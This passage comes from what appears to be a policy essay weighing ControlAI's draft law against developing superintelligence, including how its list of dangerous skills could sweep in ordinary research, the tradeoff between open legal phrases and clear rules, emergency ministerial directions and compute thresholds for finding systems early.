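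ControlAI's draft relies on those separate skills and lists four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An improvement in one of them is "material" if an expert would consider it meaningful on the evidence reasonably available at the time. That timing rule is good because it protects a developer from facts that emerge later, as when a court invalidated the company director's patents after the sale.

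But the skills are common and often useful. The draft treats work designed to materially improve one of them as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison, and good intentions are no defence. A security company could commit this offence by training a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks. The draft therefore replaces a ban that may cover too little with one that covers a good deal of ordinary research. A developer could also try to avoid learning what its system can do, which the draft discourages by punishing recklessness and having judges consider whether the developer ignored warnings or test results.

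### The case for an open phrase

The best argument for keeping a phrase like "essentially all" is that developers can design around all six techniques. Texas shows how badly a clear rule can fail when the people it restrains can easily meet its terms. The problem is worse for AI because developers can change a system faster than a legislature can change a list. With an open phrase, a court can look at the system as a whole and disregard a gap the developer left on purpose.

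The argument is convincing for a law that leads to testing or a temporary halt. It is much weaker for a law that sends people to prison, because such a law has to give fair warning and a court would probably read it narrowly anyway. A developer could design around that narrow reading too.

A legislature can keep some of the flexibility and still give fair warning by making it a crime to disobey a specific order. In ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if a dangerous skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction would have to name the system or activity and state the grounds. It could last up to six months and be renewed. Ignoring it could bring up to two years in prison. "Material risk" is as open to interpretation as anything in Delaware law, but a developer that received a direction would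 know what it had to stop.

An order is useful only if officials find the system in time. A computing threshold is well suited to finding systems early because it can trigger testing of large projects before anyone knows what they can do. It would miss some dangerous systems that took less computation, so the agency would also need power to test smaller systems when it had reason to suspect they were dangerous.
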